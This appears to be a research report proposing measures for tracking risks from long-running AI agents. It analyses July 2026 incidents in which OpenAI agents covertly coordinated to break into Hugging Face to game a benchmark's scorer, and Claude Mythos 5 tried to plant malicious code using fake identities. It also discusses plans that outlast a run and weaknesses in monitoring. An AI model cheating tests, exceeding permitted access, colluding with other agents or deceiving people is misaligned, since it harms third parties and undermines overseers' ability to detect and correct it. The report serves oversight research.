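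The table supports Cotra's reading only if "double" allows some rounding. Most of its figures are compatible with a doubling, but with an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the true figure could be above or below 2. The threshold also refers to capabilities in general, whereas AECI covers well-specified tasks.

Cotra also explains why a twofold acceleration would be a large effect. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81. That is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Cotra assumes that this progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

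pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

Tripling the pace with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it would fall considerably if AI caused only part of the acceleration.

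METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But researchers can move much faster by delegating many shorter tasks, even if no agent can do a long project alone. A company could therefore cross Anthropic's acceleration threshold well before its models could replace its research staff.

### OpenAI's research intern

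OpenAI still defines one of its main goals by how long tasks take people. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The definition gives a length but no success rate. In a separate report that November, OpenAI gave October success rates for shorter tasks. Extending those rates with METR's formula suggests that agents would complete about 18% of three-day tasks (24 working hours) without human help. This estimate is rough because three days is far longer than the four-to-eight-hour tasks in the data. An intern works under supervision, so a system that needs a few corrections could still meet the definition.

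OpenAI reports agents' runtime separately. In mid-August, its research organisation used nearly 25 hours of agent runtime, or 3.1 agent-workdays, for every eight-hour workday of human labour. This doesn't mean that agents do three times as much research as people, because some of those hours may go to failed attempts or to watching training runs.

### What the thresholds leave out

None of these companies' thresholds for AI research specifies a number of agent actions, a dependency depth or a number of tokens. Cost is used only as a condition. For example, Anthropic's threshold is met only if AI could replace its researchers at no more than five times their cost.

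The reasons are probably practical. Action and token counts can change with the scaffold even when the model's ability doesn't, and nobody can determine the dependency depth of a real research project in advance.

The time before people notice a mistake and the time before they can no longer undo it are harder to fit into a framework that classifies models, because both depend on where people use the model. Anthropic comes close to including them in its recommendations for the industry. It suggests testing whether models can carry out "irreversible" sabotage, which it says would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices, but it sets no maximum time for noticing.

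The EU's Code does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two to 15 days depending on the harm. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that takes a year to find out can still report on time.

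## Which measure tracks which risk

Most safety-framework thresholds are meant to detect dangerous capability, but an agent can also cause an accident while nobody is watching, produce more work than people can review, or pursue a harmful plan over a long period. These risks depend on different things, so each needs its own measure.

| Risk | Measure that should track it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Time horizon | It estimates the largest project that an agent can complete |
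| Accidents during unattended work | Number of external changes | Each change is a chance to do damage |
| Oversight falling behind | Detection delay, compared with the reversal window | The comparison shows whether people can act in time |
| Harmful long-range plans | Planning horizon | An agent plans for distant results only if they affect its choices |

Two incidents from July 2026 help to test these pairings, because investigators published detailed accounts of both.

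### How long the July incidents were

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the break-in. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

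The second incident happened at UK AISI. According to its *Incident Report*, agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. They had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

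The table gives each incident's length on the measures that can be recovered. The dependency depths are rough readings of the published accounts.

| Measure | Break-in at Hugging Face | Mythos 5 in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | No published figure | No published figure |
| Action count | No total; over 70,000 messages and files exchanged | No total; 17 unsanctioned actions |
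| Dependency depth | Estimate: at least 4 | Estimate: at least 3 |
| Wall-clock runtime | Several days for many runs | At most about 3 days for the unsanctioned activity |
| Tokens | Often many millions per run | Worst run reached its limit; no published figure |
| External changes | No total | No total; some of the 17 actions were only attempts |
| Detection delay | At most 2 to 3 days from first access until Hugging Face locked the agents out | At most about 3 days |
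| Reversal window | None for copied data | Open until somebody approved the code, which never happened |

Long runtimes and high token counts would not have stood out, because OpenAI had given some agents budgets large enough for many days of work. The volume of activity was a warning sign, however. On July 4, earlier agents used an internal software service so heavily that it failed, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the service, wiped the messages agents had left there, and restarted the experiments on July 7. Within about 20 hours, new agents were exchanging messages again.

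AISI also discovered its incident through unusual traffic, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system. An alarm on changes to outside services could have gone off sooner. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and downloading doesn't normally change those services. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had to create an account before it could submit its code. Creating the account could have triggered the alarm before the maintainer received anything.

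A run that goes on much longer than its task should require may also be a warning sign. An impossible task has no minimum action count, so an agent that keeps going on one is either stuck or trying something its developers didn't intend. Some of UK AISI's instructions mistakenly prohibited the only intended route to the data. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of ten runs with this fault. But AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs with correct instructions, so checking for impossible tasks would not have been enough.

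### Dangerous capability

The time horizon is the most useful measure for automated AI research or a major cyberattack, because the danger depends much more on whether an agent can finish a large project than on how long it runs. An agent that can do a month of expert work in an hour is at least as dangerous as one that needs a week.

The success rate used to measure a time horizon should match the threat. Someone who can retry a cyberattack without getting caught may need only a 10% chance of success, so the 50% horizon would understate that danger. It would overstate the danger from an agent that may get only one attempt to sabotage a well-monitored company.

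The horizons that METR measures one agent at a time probably underestimate what hundreds of agents can do together. METR believes the agents in the Hugging Face incident reached several milestones as a group that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some experiments required agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But the agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts, and METR would need more experiments to know how much the cooperation helped.

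If evaluators count a run as a failure because the agent cheated, the agent's measured time horizon falls, even if the cheating took considerable skill. Evaluators who want to rule out dangerous capability should therefore report these runs separately.

In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report that covers misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave.

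This makes evidence about capability, including time horizons, more important to the safety case, but it also means the conclusion soon goes out of date. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have roughly doubled between July and the review's publication in late October. Longer horizons would have mattered less if the conclusion had rested mainly on safeguards, provided that those kept working against more capable models. Because it rests mainly on capability, METR has to repeat the assessment for each new generation of models, which it can do only while its tasks are long enough to show what the models can't do.

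A low risk of catastrophe also doesn't rule out smaller incidents. Mythos 5 targeted the open-source project in the month that METR's judgement covered.

### Accidents during unattended work

The number of external changes an agent makes is a better guide to accidents than the number of hours it runs. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes to a company's systems over a weekend and gets 1% of them wrong, and people catch nine in ten of those mistakes while they can still be reversed. Each change then has a 0.1% chance of causing lasting damage, and the chance that at least one does is about 18%. If the agent spent the same weekend only reading documents, this risk would be zero.

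The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but an agent might instead make the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which kind of failure becomes more common as models reason and act for longer. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of the error, which remains after averaging over many attempts. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

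Suppose two coding agents each fail two of ten software tests on average. The first always fails the same two. Its error is 0.2, all of it systematic, so its incoherence is 0%. The second has a 20% chance of failing each test on every attempt. Its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 80%. The two agents need different precautions, because one trial run would expose the first agent's fault, but the second could pass a test in the trial and fail it in real use.

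Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025, generally collecting at least 30 attempts per question. The models answered questions on science, general knowledge and AI safety, and tried to fix software issues from SWE-bench. Incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting where they could measure it, and with the number of actions on the software tasks.

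Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each science question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each software task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although the two groups had similar average scores. A higher failure rate can't easily explain the software result either. If a test fails with probability *q*, its incoherence is 1 − *q*, so more frequent failure would by itself make the errors look more systematic.

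Making models larger did not consistently make them more coherent. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were more coherent on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Larger models reduced systematic error much faster than random error, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

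Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. In the example with a variance of 0.16 and a bias² of 0.04, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance to 0.005 and the incoherence from 80% to 11%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the fall in variance with o4-mini on the science questions. They note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't restore its surroundings and try again.

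They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The July incidents complicate this conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. If all 43 are treated as attempts at one task, the failure rate is 21% and the incoherence is 79%. The failure was mostly random by this measure, yet the model pursued its attack persistently within the worst run. According to XenoSpectrum, it continued after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and stopped only when it reached its token limit.

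Incoherence across runs is therefore a poor measure of how steadily an agent pursues a goal within a run. It also depends on which runs the researchers group together. Seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with faulty instructions attempted the prohibited route, an incoherence of 30%. At OpenAI, METR found that 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and that over 90% of them joined the attack. Their incoherence would be under 10%, but most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board.

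Hägele and colleagues warn that their result might not hold when training rewards the wrong thing. Their tasks had clear correct answers, and they did not think the training objectives differed meaningfully from the intended ones. Where the objectives differ, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve.

For people planning tests, how often a behaviour occurs matters as much as its cause. One run of AISI's evaluation would have missed Mythos 5's unsanctioned behaviour about 79% of the time, while ten runs would have revealed it about 90% of the time.

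### Agents that drift from their instructions

An agent may also follow its instructions less closely as a run goes on, which researchers call instruction drift or goal drift. The number of tokens since the agent last saw the instruction would be a natural measure of this risk. *ASIWorld* gives this measure some support, since agents there overlooked details of instructions they had read early on. Sinha and colleagues found a related effect in older models, which made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes.

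Forgetting doesn't explain the Hugging Face incident well. The agents' instructions clearly restricted them to one way of solving each task, and METR reports that the agents discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways around it. Agents that reached the message board once the attack was under way joined in very quickly, so joining didn't require a long history on the board.

New instructions may have mattered more than forgotten ones. Agents on the board sent each other requests and assignments, and may have treated them as legitimate. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which could have contributed, but METR did not investigate this.

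UK AISI's test isn't a clear case of drift either. The agents misjudged what the task allowed. UK AISI had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it had not expected to need such instructions.

An experiment could separate drift from a general willingness to break rules. Researchers would give an agent the same opportunity to break a rule early in some runs and late in others, and repeat the rule just before half of the late opportunities. If violations were more common late in runs but the reminder removed the difference, drift would be the likely cause. If the agent broke the rule equally often in all three conditions, shorter runs and reminders wouldn't help.

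### When oversight falls behind

Oversight works only if the detection delay stays well within the reversal window. UK AISI did fairly well on this measure. The unsanctioned activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, and the team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But AISI acknowledges that it caught the activity through general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

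Other mistakes have taken far longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic identified that set only in August, so the detection delay was at least six months. The delay came from how Anthropic selected the transcripts, and the length of the run would not have predicted it.

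Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

Token counts can show when oversight is about to fall behind, because they measure how much there is to read. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, often many millions of tokens long, and three investigators had six days to review them. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would total 1.3 billion tokens. A person who reads 20,000 tokens an hour would need 65,000 hours to read them, or more than 30 working years.

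The investigators used AI agents to do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to read 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes. It was harder to know whether to trust the results. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators then had to check. They could not rule out deception, since the model doing the analysis had also taken part in the incident.

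There was less material to review in the AISI transcripts. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports over 212,000 messages across the 122 runs, or about 1,700 per run. AISI combined automated scanning with expert review.

Detection delay and token count don't measure whether a reviewer will understand what they read. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. A reviewer who accepted the model's explanation could read every token promptly and still miss the problem. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

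### Plans that outlast a run

The planning horizon is the right measure for harmful long-range plans, but it is hard to observe. The best available evidence is an agent giving something up now for a later benefit. At OpenAI, some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scoring worked. They also set up automated tools to send information to the group after their runs had ended. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which later coordinated hundreds of agents. In AISI's test, one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

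These plans therefore outlasted some of the runs that contributed to them. Limiting the length of each run won't limit the length of a project if agents can pass their work on. Stopping many agents at once may work better. Early on July 12, a large share of OpenAI's agents stopped at the same time, including all of the attack's main coordinators. Activity dropped well before Hugging Face locked out the rest. METR doesn't know why they stopped, and the attack had also failed to produce what the agents were looking for.

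None of this shows the year-long planning that worries Cohen and colleagues, because the project lasted days and its aim was to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the METR investigation, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, despite their efforts to fool the automated scorer. But the incident weakens one reason for reassurance, because if agents will make sacrifices for another agent's later success, evaluators can't assume that an agent's plans end with its run.

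Evaluators could measure this more directly by offering an agent a choice between a higher score now and a benefit to another agent later. Varying the delay would show how distant the benefit can be and still influence the choice. An agent might behave differently if it recognised the test, so a short measured horizon would be weaker evidence than a long one.

### One number or several

The strongest case for relying on a single measure is that people have to make decisions with it. A threshold needs a number that a company can't easily reinterpret, and the time horizon is the best candidate because it allows comparisons between models released years apart. With ten measures, a company could emphasise whichever made its model look safest. If the ten were independent and each had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, about 40% of reviews would include at least one, and people might start to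 ignore the alarms. In its October review, METR judged the risk to be low mainly because of limited capability, which strengthens the case for a single measure.

One reason to use a profile is that these measures describe different things. Wang, Wen and colleagues argue that no single step count defines a long task. No single step count defines the harm a run can do, either. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Its time horizon was the same in all of them, so AISI couldn't have used that measure to decide which runs to stop.

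A time horizon can also rank models wrongly if people use it to predict unsanctioned actions. XenoSpectrum reports that both Anthropic and AISI found much less of this behaviour in newer models, which usually have longer horizons. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were more cautious because they recognised the test.

A profile can use only some of the ten measures and report them separately instead of combining them into a score. A company could use the time horizon to decide which models need stronger precautions, a limit on external changes to decide what an agent may do unattended, and the reversal window to decide how often people check on it. Each warning would then call for a particular response, which would make it harder to dismiss. The profile would still lack the planning horizon, because no evaluator has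 an established way to measure it.
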